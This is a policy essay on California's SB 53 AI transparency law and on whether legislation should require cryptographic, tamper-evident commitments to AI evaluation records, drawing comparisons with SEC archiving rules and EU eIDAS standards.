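California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, on September 29, 2025. The law requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

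*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi et al. think California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems.

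Publishing a transparency report online offers some protection against tampering, because anyone can save a copy and the developer can't quietly replace it. But the transcripts behind the report can stay inside the company. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed all its cyberattack tests. A state official who wants to verify this needs to see the transcripts of the 1,000 runs, with some assurance that nobody has edited them since the report came out.

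A developer could provide that assurance by printing the tree head of its evaluation log, a single line of text, in the report. The official would still have to ask for the records and check them. The large developers are unlikely to keep a separate archive for each state, so if California, New York or Illinois required this line, the other two states would probably benefit.

### Should a law require a particular technique?

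Measure 1.3 is quite close to a rule that securities firms asked the SEC for, based on "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because examiners would have had nothing definite to test.

One reason for a firmer legal requirement is that nobody can create this evidence after a dispute begins. Developers also have little reason to create it voluntarily, because a developer that commits to every result gives future plaintiffs proof of what it knew, while a competitor with editable files avoids that risk. A legal duty would expose both to the same risk, and the hashing takes little computation.

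The SEC's experience is a warning, however, that even a rule that specifies a format rather than a technology may need revision. The agency had to reinterpret its 1997 rule twice and then amend it because firms had changed how they kept their records, even though write-once storage still worked.

A law that named a specific cryptographic function could require developers to keep using it after it was no longer safe, as a 2009 law requiring SHA-1 would today.

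Permanent records might also discourage testing. If a failed run becomes evidence that the developer can never withdraw, its lawyers may advise staff to run fewer dangerous tests, or to try the prompts by hand and start the official test only when they expect a pass. This worry is realistic, because brokers' employees moved their conversations to personal phones despite a strict archiving rule. Legislators could make certain tests compulsory, but they would have to decide which ones, and those tests would also become outdated.

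Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in AI policy, where acting early can entrench rules that don't work but waiting can leave society unprotected. For record-keeping, acting early looks less risky than waiting. A badly chosen safety threshold could block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one, whereas a badly designed hashing rule would mostly waste engineers' time, as long as it didn't discourage them from testing.

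The best compromise is probably for the law to specify the required result and leave the method to a technical standard. The law could require that an independent party receive a cryptographic commitment to each evaluation record as soon as the run ends, that the original remain readable for ten years, and that officials be able to check any record they choose. The standard would name the hash function and file format, and a committee could update it without new legislation. The EU already divides its rules on qualified timestamps this way, between the eIDAS regulation and a separate list of technical standards.

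The law itself should require that changes to records be detectable, rather than leave this to the standard too. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lets each organization identify its own integrity requirements, so a developer that wants to hide a run will identify few.
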